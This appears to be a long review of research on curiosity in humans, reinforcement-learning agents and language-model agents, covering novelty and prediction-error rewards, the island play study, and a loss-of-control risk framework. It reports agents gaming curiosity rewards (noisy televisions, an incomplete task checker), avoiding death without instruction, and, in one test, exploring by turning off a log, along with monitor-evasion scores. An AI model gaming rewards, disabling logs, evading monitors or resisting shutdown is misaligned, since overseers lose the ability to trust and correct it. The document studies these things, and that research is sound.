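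According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers recruited children at a museum and adults on the Berkeley campus, and analysed data from 26 children and 24 adults. A short video explained what the buttons did, but nobody told the players what to aim for and the game showed no score. They could play for up to 20 minutes or stop early. The researchers measured progress by counting achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Some achievements were possible only after others. The players didn't know that anyone was counting them.

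The researchers then calculated three quantities from the recording of each game. Entropy was the variety of situations the player got into. Information gain was the average novelty of the changes the player observed, a looser meaning than the change in beliefs that theorists usually intend. Empowerment was how much influence the player had over the surroundings.

Entropy, information gain and empowerment all rose with progress in both adults and children. In children, entropy and empowerment were more strongly linked with progress than information gain was.

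The result for information gain is the least secure, because it did not consistently track people's progress in the 2025 preprint but does in the published paper. All three quantities depend on how the researchers describe a situation in the game to the computer. For example, if they count every arrangement of trees as a different situation, a walk through a forest appears to contain a lot of novelty.

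In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. A new player soon sees most of what the landscape contains, but each new tool adds to what the player can do. Lidayan and colleagues take this to mean that explorers look for variety first and control later, and they suggest that designers could reward agents in that order.

The evidence does not fully support that reading. Skilful players survive longer, so they see and build more, whatever they are curious about. The link with empowerment may also come partly from how progress is measured, since making a tool counts as progress and also gives the player more options. Testing whether people seek control would require offering them a choice between control and something else.

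The four agents did badly compared with people. One acted at random. Two trained on intrinsic rewards, one for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory and the other for getting into varied situations. The fourth earned a point for each new achievement in each life, and a tenth of a point for gaining health. The three that learned had a million time-steps each, whereas 20 minutes of human play is about 6,000. They needed more than 100 times as much experience as people to reach similar scores.

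The two curious agents explored less effectively than the adults. They also reached no higher entropy or empowerment than the agent trained on achievements, even though one of them was rewarded for variety. Perhaps an agent has to learn to eat and defend itself before it can see much of the world, and only the agent trained on achievements had a direct reason to learn that.

However, the people started with much more knowledge than the agents. Most of the children and about half of the adults had played Minecraft, and presumably all of them knew that trees are made of wood. The agents were small networks that began with no knowledge, so the gap may be due more to what people already knew than to the quality of their curiosity. A language model, which has read about Minecraft, would be a closer match to people.

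Some of the children talked to themselves as they played. Among the ten who said enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", unlocked achievements faster, with a correlation of 0.8. Asking questions made no difference. Ten children is a small sample, so this is only a hint that the successful ones were turning general curiosity into particular aims.

### What people will put up with to find out

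The players in these games risked only wasted time. *Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, cites a 2020 experiment by Lau and colleagues in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, though few of them probably needed to know it. Monkeys also give up some of their juice to find out what reward is coming.

People will shock themselves to find out what it feels like. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, participants who were supposed to be enjoying their own thoughts had a device that could deliver four kinds of shock. Most people tried all four, whereas someone looking for thrills should have preferred the strong one. Many said afterwards that they had been curious, for instance about how two shocks differed. Fewer people used the device in a second study, where they felt each shock before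 the thinking began. These results fit curiosity well, though some participants also said that they distrusted the set-up and wanted to test it.

After making a choice, people often want to know how the alternative would have turned out, although the answer can only be useful if they face the same choice again and may well make them feel regret. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) describe this urge as strong, and studied it by scanning people's brains while they played a game about taking risks.

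Abir and Shohamy found in 2026 that satisfying curiosity leads to more curiosity. Murayama's reward-learning framework would predict this, since each answer reveals further gaps in what a person knows. This makes curiosity unlike hunger, which goes away for a while after a meal. If a person is curious about something dangerous, partly satisfying that curiosity may not stop them from pursuing it.

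### Whether curiosity is an end or a disguised means

People who risk an electric shock to learn how a magic trick works seem to want knowledge for its own sake, but they might also seek it because knowledge tends to be useful, without checking whether it will be useful this time.

In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) found that people were drawn to unfamiliar options even though how familiar an option looked had nothing to do with what it paid. Activity in the striatum, part of the brain's reward network, accompanied these choices. Outside the laboratory, an unfamiliar option is usually also an uncertain one, which may turn out better than expected. Wittmann and colleagues think the brain uses novelty as a quick stand-in for this uncertainty. This habit generally serves people well, but it reduced their earnings in the experiment.

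Xiang and Gershman have proposed a model in which the drive to improve comes from planning. An invented example shows how planning could produce this drive without a separate taste for learning. A darts player has ten rounds left and wins £1 each time she hits the target, which she does 20% of the time. If she gives up two rounds to practise, she will hit it 50% of the time afterwards. She would earn an average of £2 by playing all ten rounds now, or £4 by practising first and playing the remaining eight. So she practises, and an onlooker might think she enjoys getting better. With only three rounds left, she would earn an average of £0.50 by practising first and £0.60 by playing them all, so she would play instead.

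The two explanations therefore predict different behaviour near the end. Someone who practises for a later benefit should stop once there is too little time left to benefit, whereas someone who enjoys improving has no reason to stop. The monster game gives some evidence on this. Players knew that they had 250 turns and would get $1 regardless, so those in the free group had nothing to gain by mastering a difficult family, but 52 of them mastered all three. Someone who practised only for a later benefit would have clicked through as quickly as possible. But people spend their lives in situations where skill is useful later, and they may carry the habit of improving into a game where it isn't.

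Curiosity could be an end in itself for a person even if it exists because it was useful to that person's ancestors, just as evolution did not make passing on genes people's overriding aim. A system that could work out the value of each piece of information would have less need of a general liking for information, which bears on the claim that a powerful AI would pursue knowledge only as a means.

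Gruaz and colleagues used simulations to study what curiosity might be useful for. They generated many small artificial worlds that differed in size, randomness and other features, and placed agents in them that each sought one of six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment. They measured how much of the world the agents discovered, how accurately they learned its workings, and how evenly they kept visiting all of it. Even coverage matters in a changing world because food may later appear in a place that was empty before.

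With few exceptions, agents that sought information gain were best at discovering the world and learning how it worked, and agents that sought novelty were best at visiting it evenly. Agents that sought a mixture of the two came close to the best result on all three standards in every class of world. They were also very good at collecting ordinary rewards that the researchers had placed in the worlds. So a creature that cared about novelty and information for their own sakes would often be good at finding food, even if it wasn't looking for any. Evolution could therefore have favoured such a creature, but these results don't show that it did.

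The ranking of the rewards depended heavily on the kind of world, which may be why experiments on people keep producing different results. Seeking novelty wastes time in a random maze but could be useful where things change. Gruaz and colleagues can also use their program to search for worlds in which agents with different intrinsic rewards behave as differently as possible, and they propose using these as the mazes for future experiments on people and animals.

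## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents rewarded for novelty

When an agent trained on a curiosity reward does something unintended, engineers can often trace the behaviour to the reward formula they wrote. The best-known experiments with such agents date from 2017 and 2018, which is old by the standards of AI, and they used small networks that learned video games from scratch.

### Turning prediction error into a reward

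Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen after it acted. The obvious way to do this is to have the agent predict every pixel of the next image. But leaves blowing in the wind could then hold the agent's attention like a noisy TV. Pathak and colleagues wanted it to predict only things that it could affect or that could affect it. Their method repeats these steps:

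1. The agent sees an image, presses a button and sees the next image.
2. A network called the encoder turns each image into a list of 288 numbers.
3. A second network takes both lists and guesses which button the agent pressed. Training adjusts the encoder to improve this guess, so the encoder keeps information about the effects of the agent's actions and has no reason to keep the leaves.
4. A third network takes the first list and the button, and predicts the second list.
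5. The agent's reward is half the squared distance between the predicted list and the real one, multiplied by a constant.
6. The third network learns from its error, so the same event earns less next time.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers and the constant were 1. If the network predicts (3, 1) and the real list is (3, 4), the agent's reward is ½ × 3² = 4.5. If the network later predicts (3, 3) for the same event, the reward is 0.5.

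Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room level of the game Doom, where the agent earned a point only for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, the curious agent learned to find the vest every time, while an agent with the same learning algorithm but no curiosity never found it. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two-thirds of runs, though there seem to have been only three. It also succeeded when the researchers covered 40% of its view with static, but the static badly hampered an agent that predicted pixels.

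In Super Mario Bros., the agent received no reward from the game, but it learned to dodge and kill enemies and crossed more than 30% of the first level. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

This agent showed something like boredom when the researchers moved it to the third level. It covered an average distance of 319 at first, but only 98 after more training there on curiosity alone. It couldn't get past a hard spot and could already predict everything leading up to that spot, so it received almost no reward and its skill decayed.

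### Fifty-four environments without a score

A year later, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a game of Pong between two curious players, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. They used the games' scores only to judge how well the agents played.

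Curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with Pathak's encoder, and in 70% with an encoder that had fixed random weights. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents did about as well as agents trained on the score. A curious agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Mario reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses.

Burda and colleagues think the agents succeeded partly because of how games are designed. Designers keep players interested by putting new scenes and challenges behind each success, so an agent looking for novelty tends to succeed too. Few jobs offer this kind of novelty for good work. An accountant who reconciles one set of books correctly moves on to another much like it. Even in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than agents that played at random.

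In OpenAI's blog post about this work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, the curious agent bowled better than agents trained on a simplified version of the score. The researchers think it was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. Someone who saw only the results might have concluded that the agent cared about bowling, but it might have bowled worse if the scoreboard had been more predictable.

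A curiosity reward also helped agents reach a goal. In a nine-room maze where agents earned one point for reaching the last room, those trained on the point alone never reached it, while those that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. On five Atari games with rare rewards, adding a curiosity reward with a weight of 0.01 improved the score in four.

### Staying alive and keeping the ball in play

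Most game-playing agents receive a signal when a game ends, and the training algorithm counts no reward after that point. An agent that earns reward at every step therefore has a reason to stay alive. Burda and colleagues removed the signal to see how a curious agent would behave without it. After dying, the agent saw the start of the game again and went on earning reward, so death was something "to be avoided only if it is boring".

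Agents rewarded for novelty avoided running out of lives in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. When the player runs out of lives, the full wall comes back, and the agent has seen that wall many times.

Suppose an agent earns a novelty reward of 1 per step in the unfamiliar part of a game and 0.1 per step in the opening, which takes 50 steps. If dying sends the agent back to the start, it forgoes about 50 × 0.9 = 45 in reward each time it dies, even though the reward includes no explicit penalty for dying.

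The agent acted to preserve itself, though nobody specified that behavior. Staying alive helped it find novelty, as it would help with many other goals, so training reinforced whatever kept it alive. The agent didn't need a concept of death, and may only have learned to keep the ball from getting past the paddle. If each death had led to a new level, the same reward would have encouraged dying.

Curiosity can also draw an agent towards danger. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for both novelty and points in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and locked rooms. Once an agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach and the agent had seldom been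 in them. So a curious agent may take risks even if it avoids dying.

A reward for novelty can conflict with the purpose of a task. OpenAI reports that a curious agent trained against the built-in opponent in Pong tried to prolong the game instead of winning. Winning a point stops the rally and returns the game to a familiar starting position, so a curious agent gains little from it. When the same curious network controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

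### Televisions and doorways

Burda and colleagues tested the noisy TV problem by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Pathak's encoder had filtered out the static in Doom because the agent's actions didn't affect it. That reason didn't apply to the television, since the agent could change the channel.

The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. An agent that can produce its own randomness can earn curiosity rewards without making any progress, which fits the definition of reward hacking.

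The researchers had not noticed this problem in ordinary games, but it appeared in Montezuma's Revenge even though no television had been added. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent in a doorway therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next room, and one rewarded for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

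Their solution, random network distillation, changes what the agent has to predict. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to produce the same list from the same image, and its error is the agent's reward. The first network always produces the same list for a given image, so a familiar doorway soon earns very little. OpenAI calls the method immune to noisy televisions. However, each burst of static is a new image, so the reward for static fades only once the second network can match the first on static in general.

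With the new reward added to the game's score, the agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 400 for an agent using the older kind of curiosity. It was still poor at planning. To finish the first level, a player must save two of the four keys for the last two doors, but the agent usually used them on doors that were easier to find. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) later did better than both Pathak's method and random network distillation on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest.

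### From games to deployed agents

These games make it easier to find the causes of an agent's behavior. The agents were not trained on stories about robots that refuse to be switched off, so their avoidance of death must have come from the reward, the training and the game. The cause is much harder to identify when a language model does something similar, because its training data includes many such stories.

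These experiments are less useful for predicting how strong such behaviour would be elsewhere. In Breakout, dying leads to a short period with little novelty, and an agent dies often enough in training to learn to avoid it. A deployed agent may never have experienced being switched off. Whether its training gave it any reason to avoid this could depend on a technical choice, such as whether the algorithm counted rewards beyond the end of each task.

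Exploring was also nearly harmless in the games because the agents had no files to delete or grading program to edit. The agents that lost their skills or watched television were still learning from a curiosity reward, whereas a language model has usually stopped learning by the time people use it.

### Ignoring the goal in a maze

Several years before Pathak's work, Lehman and Stanley (2011) made a stronger case for novelty in *Abandoning Objectives*, arguing that some problems are easiest to solve by ignoring the goal. They bred small networks to steer a robot through a maze, keeping and altering the best-scoring networks in each generation. This method is evolution rather than reinforcement learning, but both use a score.

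One score measured how close the robot finished to the goal. The other measured novelty as the average distance between the robot's final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, past and present. The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot could score well for closeness by driving into one. Robots on the correct route had to move away from the goal first, so they scored worse for closeness.

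Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 when selecting for closeness and 4 when selecting at random. In an easier maze, novelty search and selecting for closeness both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about a third as many attempts. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search was better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

Novelty search escaped the dead ends because it did not reward closeness to the goal, but a robot could still raise its novelty score without learning anything about mazes. When the researchers removed two outer walls, robots could do this by driving off across open ground in a slightly different direction each time. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in 2, so returning to that objective did not help.

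The measure of novelty was also based on some knowledge of the goal. Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot finished, and reaching the goal means finishing in a particular place. The details did not matter much, since the method worked about as well when they recorded 200 positions along the route. But if they had compared the sounds of the robots' motors, a robot could have scored highly for novelty without leaving the start.

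### Asking a language model what is interesting

Lehman and Stanley later joined a team that tried to replace such formulas with human judgment. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) addressed a weakness of learning progress as a measure. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can make progress at collecting two, then three, without learning much of interest. They reasoned that language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting or boring, and could help choose what an agent practises.

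OMNI regularly tests the agent and favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It also gives a language model a list of tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's selection weight by 0.001.

The team tested this in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game, with the need to survive removed. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 impossible ones. They also used BabyAI, a small grid world with 1,364 tasks, and a simulated kitchen in which GPT-4 invented the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks that agents learned:

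| Setting | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and repetitive tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a 20% success rate in Crafter and BabyAI, and at 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, OMNI's agents learned more of both the interesting and the boring tasks, even though they practised the boring ones far less, presumably because an agent that can make a pickaxe can also collect several pieces of wood.

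These results show that a language model can recognise repetition and suggest a sensible next task. They are weaker evidence that it can identify what is interesting, because in Crafter the researchers had defined "boring" themselves. In the kitchen experiment, the other two methods used randomly generated tasks, many of which were too hard, so OMNI may have done better partly because GPT-4 proposed easier ones.

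OMNI used interest to choose tasks, but it rewarded the agents for completing them, not for interest. The agents could therefore still exploit flaws in the reward. In one example, GPT-4 proposed slicing a potato with a knife and wrote code to check the result. The code checked that a potato was visible, then a knife, and then that the potato was sliced, but not that the agent had used the knife.

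Zhang and colleagues expect their measure of interestingness to have problems of its own. A system trained to produce tasks that the language model rates as interesting might find uninteresting tasks that the model still rates highly. They suggest updating the model with human feedback, which would help as long as people could spot these tasks.

### Curiosity without retraining

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. The usual method is to retrain the agent's model after each observation and see how much it improves, which is slow. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to avoid the retraining by using in-context learning, the ability of some models to pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights.

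The method gives a model a record of everything the agent has observed, hides one observation, and measures how much worse the model predicts what came later. Suppose an agent is playing the code-breaking game Mastermind. The model gives the later results a probability of 1 in 16 when the result of the third guess is hidden, and 1 in 4 when it is included. Including it makes the probability four times as high, so the third guess earns log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

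Elmoznino and colleagues proved that this works when the result of each trial depends on what the agent chooses to test and not on the previous trial, as in a series of separate experiments. As the record gets longer, the average reward approaches the true information gain.

They also proved that no reward calculated from a limited number of the model's predictions can match information gain in every world where one step affects the next. An observation can improve predictions without teaching the agent anything lasting. For example, seeing where a ball is now helps an observer predict where it will be a moment later, even if the observer already knows all the physics.

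They tested the method on Mastermind, on a game of discovering what potions do, and on estimating an unknown function from measurements that were noisier in some places than others. Without noise, an agent rewarded for surprise did as well at Mastermind as one trained directly on the task. In a noisy version, where one colour in a guess could be randomly replaced before scoring, the agent rewarded for surprise did worse than one guessing at random, but agents trained with the new reward still did well.

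As training continued in the measurement task, the agent rewarded for surprise earned more and more reward by measuring in the noisy places. The reward was meant to encourage useful measurements, but the agent's measurements became less and less useful for estimating the function.

The same problem could arise if a developer added a curiosity bonus to the training of a language model. A bonus for answers that are hard to predict would reward gibberish, and only the reward for correct answers would discourage it. A bonus for information gain would be safer in principle, but Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large models' predictions often don't match the probabilities that correct reasoning would give. A model that predicts well while an agent acts at random may also predict badly once the agent starts looking for informative situations. A coding agent's steps aren't separate experiments,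 because each edit changes what the next command will return, so an information-gain bonus could partly reward something other than learning.

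## Tests and observations of curiosity in language-model agents

Researchers can also look for curiosity in language models that nobody has rewarded for it. They can ask a model how much it wants to do a task, offer it a choice, or leave it alone and watch what it does.

### How models rate their own motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do 1,305 tasks. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral, all well behind the best models of 2026. The tasks included explaining computer code, which tended to get high ratings, and counting from one to a billion, which got low ones.

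The ratings were consistent. Each model rated every task twice, and the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. A model's two ratings of the same task typically differed by about 5 points, though Llama's differed by about 16.

The ratings also predicted what the models chose. In separate sessions, Nahum and colleagues showed each model pairs of tasks and told it to pick one and do it. They stopped the model once it had picked, but it had no way to predict this. They gave each model every pair twice. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

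The researchers measured performance by having a language model grade the answers on qualities such as completeness, effort and attention to detail. The ratings that models gave before a task had a correlation of 0.33 with the overall grade. At that strength, about 61% of the tasks that a model rated above its median rating would also score above its median grade.

Part of this link may come from tasks that the models couldn't or wouldn't do. The collection included physical and illegal tasks, and models explained their low ratings with words like "unethical" as well as "tedious". A model that refuses a task will get a poor grade however interesting the task is.

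The ratings may also reflect what people write about tasks. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to estimate how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' own ratings correlated more strongly with the estimates for people (0.47) than with those for AI (0.39). For example, participants expected an AI to have little motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, but the models reported high motivation, much as a person might. Since a language model can't work at a shelter, this rating seems to reflect how people talk about animal shelters more than anything the model is inclined to do.

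### Promises, threats and discouragement

Nahum and colleagues then tested ten short statements, placing each before a task. One promised $1,000 for success. Others threatened punishment or a loss of money, appealed to guilt or a larger purpose, or offered encouragement. Two discouraged the model by calling the task futile or meaningless.

The discouraging statements lowered the models' ratings and made their answers shorter, less thorough and worse. The other eight statements raised the ratings, but only some of them improved effort or performance, and only in some models. The threat of losing money worked better than the promise of gaining it for every model except Llama.

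The drop in effort after discouragement could be a kind of obedience rather than a loss of interest. The statement about futility included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions could treat as permission to do less.

The researchers didn't withdraw a promised reward in any of the ten conditions, so this experiment can't show whether language models have anything like the undermining effect. Each statement applied to a single session, and the models remembered nothing from one session to the next. In some sessions the researchers threatened the model with a loss of money, but they didn't tell it that payment had ended. After some tasks, they asked models how motivated they would be to do a similar one, but didn't first tell them that there would be no more money.

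A closer copy of Deci's experiments would take place within one conversation. The researcher would promise a model money for one kind of task, later announce that the money had run out, and then let the model choose freely between that kind of task and others. A second group of models would need to receive the money unexpectedly, like the nursery school children who hadn't expected a certificate.

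The existing results don't show whether a model treats an offer of pay as a sign that a task is dull, as Bénabou and Tirole's theory would suggest. Promising $1,000 raised the models' ratings of overall motivation, but those ratings could include the appeal of the money, which would hide any fall in interest in the task.

### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) at MIT came closer to giving a language model free time, with no task and no score. They gave a coding assistant, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a body on a small simulated island with hills, platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received the position of every object as text, and it could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. Throwing the rock hard enough made extra cubes appear, but the researchers left the agent to discover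 this.

Thirteen agents started from identical conditions and ran for 30 hours each. Every hour, a program cleared each agent's conversation and reset the island to its starting state. Each agent kept a folder of files, including a diary of events and a notebook of facts and techniques, so it could carry knowledge into the next hour only by writing it down.

The agents built towers, climbed, laid out pictures with the cubes, invented sports and ran experiments, but they divided their time very differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, the first in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Agent 9 spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes and later used cubes as bowling pins. Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform, and it drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

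Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play that they took from writers such as the historian Johan Huizinga:

- **Rules of the player's own making.** One agent circled a monument it had built by hopping between eight cubes, under the condition that it must not touch the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** One agent's game of throwing and catching a cube grew over many hours into juggling.
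- **Make-believe.** An agent arranged the cubes as a clock face and, when the real time reached four o'clock, stood where the hour hand would point.
- **Activity for its own sake.** Agents set themselves goals that served no further purpose, and dropped or changed them easily.

In one episode, an agent recorded a "marathon" of 50 juggling cycles, then checked the timing and found that it had grabbed the cube again before the cube could fly. It cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules. This is the opposite of reward hacking, although the agent had nothing to gain from keeping a false record.

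Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents did more than replay examples from their training data, because the agents learned things about a world that didn't exist when Claude was trained. This is a good argument that they learned, but a model could still take the idea of bowling from the many descriptions of bowling it has read. Cloos and colleagues don't claim that the agents enjoyed themselves.

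### What the agents learned by playing

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each. They gave the same tasks to 13 new agents that had the same underlying model but empty notebooks.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
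| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar | Similar |

The island starts with only enough cubes for two five-block towers, so an agent that built a third must have known or found out that the rock makes more cubes. Nearly all the experienced agents had found this out while playing, when they had no reason to expect a test on it.

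The underlying model hadn't changed, so any advantage had to come from the files. To check this, the researchers deleted specific knowledge from three agents' files and ran each task five more times. When they removed every mention of the rock trick from agent 2's files, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other tasks stayed about the same.

Agent 1 had found that a block goes much higher when thrown mid-jump. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. In the task that allowed climbing, however, it got more objects onto the Spire without the notes, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

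By playing on the island with no goal, six agents discovered that throwing in mid-jump worked. The researchers hadn't known this, since they had used OpenAI's Codex to write the simulator and Codex had added the rule without being asked. Similarly, novelty search found routes through Lehman and Stanley's maze that a robot heading for the goal would miss.

The notes could also do harm. Agent 7 had written, wrongly, that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. Its towers got taller once the researchers deleted this note. Agent 12 had marked as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time trying. It followed this advice for the whole 30 hours and in the tests afterwards. A curious agent that trusts its own notes can stop exploring because of one bad early experiment.

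### How much the instructions explain

One of the agents' files described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, and they were instructed to adopt this character. An agent that explores under those instructions may only be following them.

Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents without the description and with a much shorter set of instructions. They found no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description doesn't seem necessary, at least for this model. But five agents are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The comparison also covered only which activities the agents recorded, not how long they spent on each or how playful they were.

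The five agents also had some prompting, because they still had the memory files. The notebook template had sections for techniques and untested hypotheses, with an instruction to note what evidence would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An empty notebook like this gives a model a reason to do experiments.

All the agents also needed prompting to keep going. Whenever one stopped, a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." This makes the island a poor equivalent of the free-choice test, where nobody urges the person to carry on. In trials without the hourly reset, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. It is hard to tell whether they lost interest or just handled a very long conversation badly.

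The choice of model seems to matter more than the description. The researchers ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the text about curiosity, and both groups did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. The two groups also ran in different coding programs, Codex and Kimi Code, so the programs may explain some of the difference.

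Within the Claude family, the larger models played more. Cloos and colleagues had another Claude model, Opus 5, score transcripts for the four signs of play without being told which model had produced them. Over the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models compared, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. The scores add up over episodes, so a model that can do more on the island has more chances to raise its score. The scores therefore partly measure ability.

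An earlier experiment with a much smaller model went less well. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, read and write files. They told it to be curious and to set its own tasks. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to detect square numbers, all common exercises in the text that models learn from.

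The researchers' agent explored the folder only if the instructions encouraged it to, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and set itself the same one again. Its behavior became more varied when the researchers told it to store each task with its actions and their results. When a user asked for something more novel, it adjusted its next task but didn't write the advice down, so the effect didn't last.

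The island agents had a much more capable model, a detailed template for their notes and a world with many objects to throw, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. But both experiments suggest that variety depends on record-keeping. At the start of each session, agent 12 read a list of the figures it had already made and picked one that wasn't on it. The list worked like a visit count, with every new figure starting from zero. Without a list, an agent that starts each session fresh may treat a leap-year checker as a new idea every time.

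### Curiosity as a risk factor

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, list curiosity among five motives that could lead a model away from what people intend. They define curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or the authorised scope. The other four motives are self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy, which is seeking a user's approval at the expense of truth or safety.

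Two tests measured curiosity. In the first, a model received 200 ambiguous requests, and its score was the share it answered with a clarifying question. In the second, it answered 150 multiple-choice questions in which it could explore something unknown only by compromising safety. For example, a question might let an agent open a file outside its task if it first turned off a log. The score was the share of questions on which the model chose to explore.

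The second test fits their definition well, but the first is a strange measure of risk. If a user writes "delete the old version" and there are two old versions, an assistant should ask which one. A model that checks before acting would get a higher curiosity score, and therefore a higher risk score, than one that guesses.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several from Chinese companies. The models generally scored lower for curiosity than for the other motives. On a scale from 0 to 1, many scored around 0.5 or more for sycophancy and for favouring AI. The researchers chart each model's curiosity score without printing the figures, but their choices in a later experiment imply that Qwen3.5-27B scored no higher than 0.3. When they turned on step-by-step reasoning in three Qwen models, the average score across the five motives rose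 by 18% to 33%, and the score for favouring AI rose most.

Each model also has an overall risk score, which is the product of three averages:

risk = motive × capability × evasion

Capability covers skills such as hacking, and evasion covers ways of getting past a monitor. Across the 13 models, the risk score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often models took a harmful action in a simulation without the monitor noticing. This correlation is strong but provides little evidence about curiosity, which is only one of the five motives. For example, a model that scores 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion has a total risk of 0.096. If only its curiosity score rose, by 0.2, the motive average would rise to 0.44 and the total to about 0.106. Huang and colleagues report no separate link between curiosity and the other traits, or between curiosity and harmful actions.

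In one of their experiments, they gave Qwen3.5-27B further training to weaken the three motives on which it scored highest, which didn't include curiosity, and its rate of harmful, undetected actions fell from 32% to 25%. Training against all five motives, which added curiosity and power-seeking, also brought the rate down to 25%. This suggests that neither of those two was an important cause of this model's failures. But the model had low scores for both to begin with, and the result might be different for one with a stronger urge to explore.

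### Whether agents investigate or only sample

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents aren't curious, however varied their behaviour looks. Their argument builds on co-author Schmidhuber's theory that curiosity is a drive to improve one's predictions. A language model in use is a fixed rule for turning a text into probabilities for the next word. Developers can make its output more varied by sampling less likely words or trying many answers, but neither improves the model's understanding of the world it acts in.

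They give the example of two agents studying a new material. The first produces many hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and records the failures. The second works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that would best distinguish between them, and uses the result to choose the next one. Both agents try many things, but only the second chooses its experiments in order to learn.

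Amayuelas and colleagues set five conditions for a curious agent:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Predicting its own output doesn't count.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it is observing now, and not only because of earlier training.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much they are likely to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its context, the text that the model can currently see.
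5. It decides for itself what to investigate. This applies only when nobody has given it a question.

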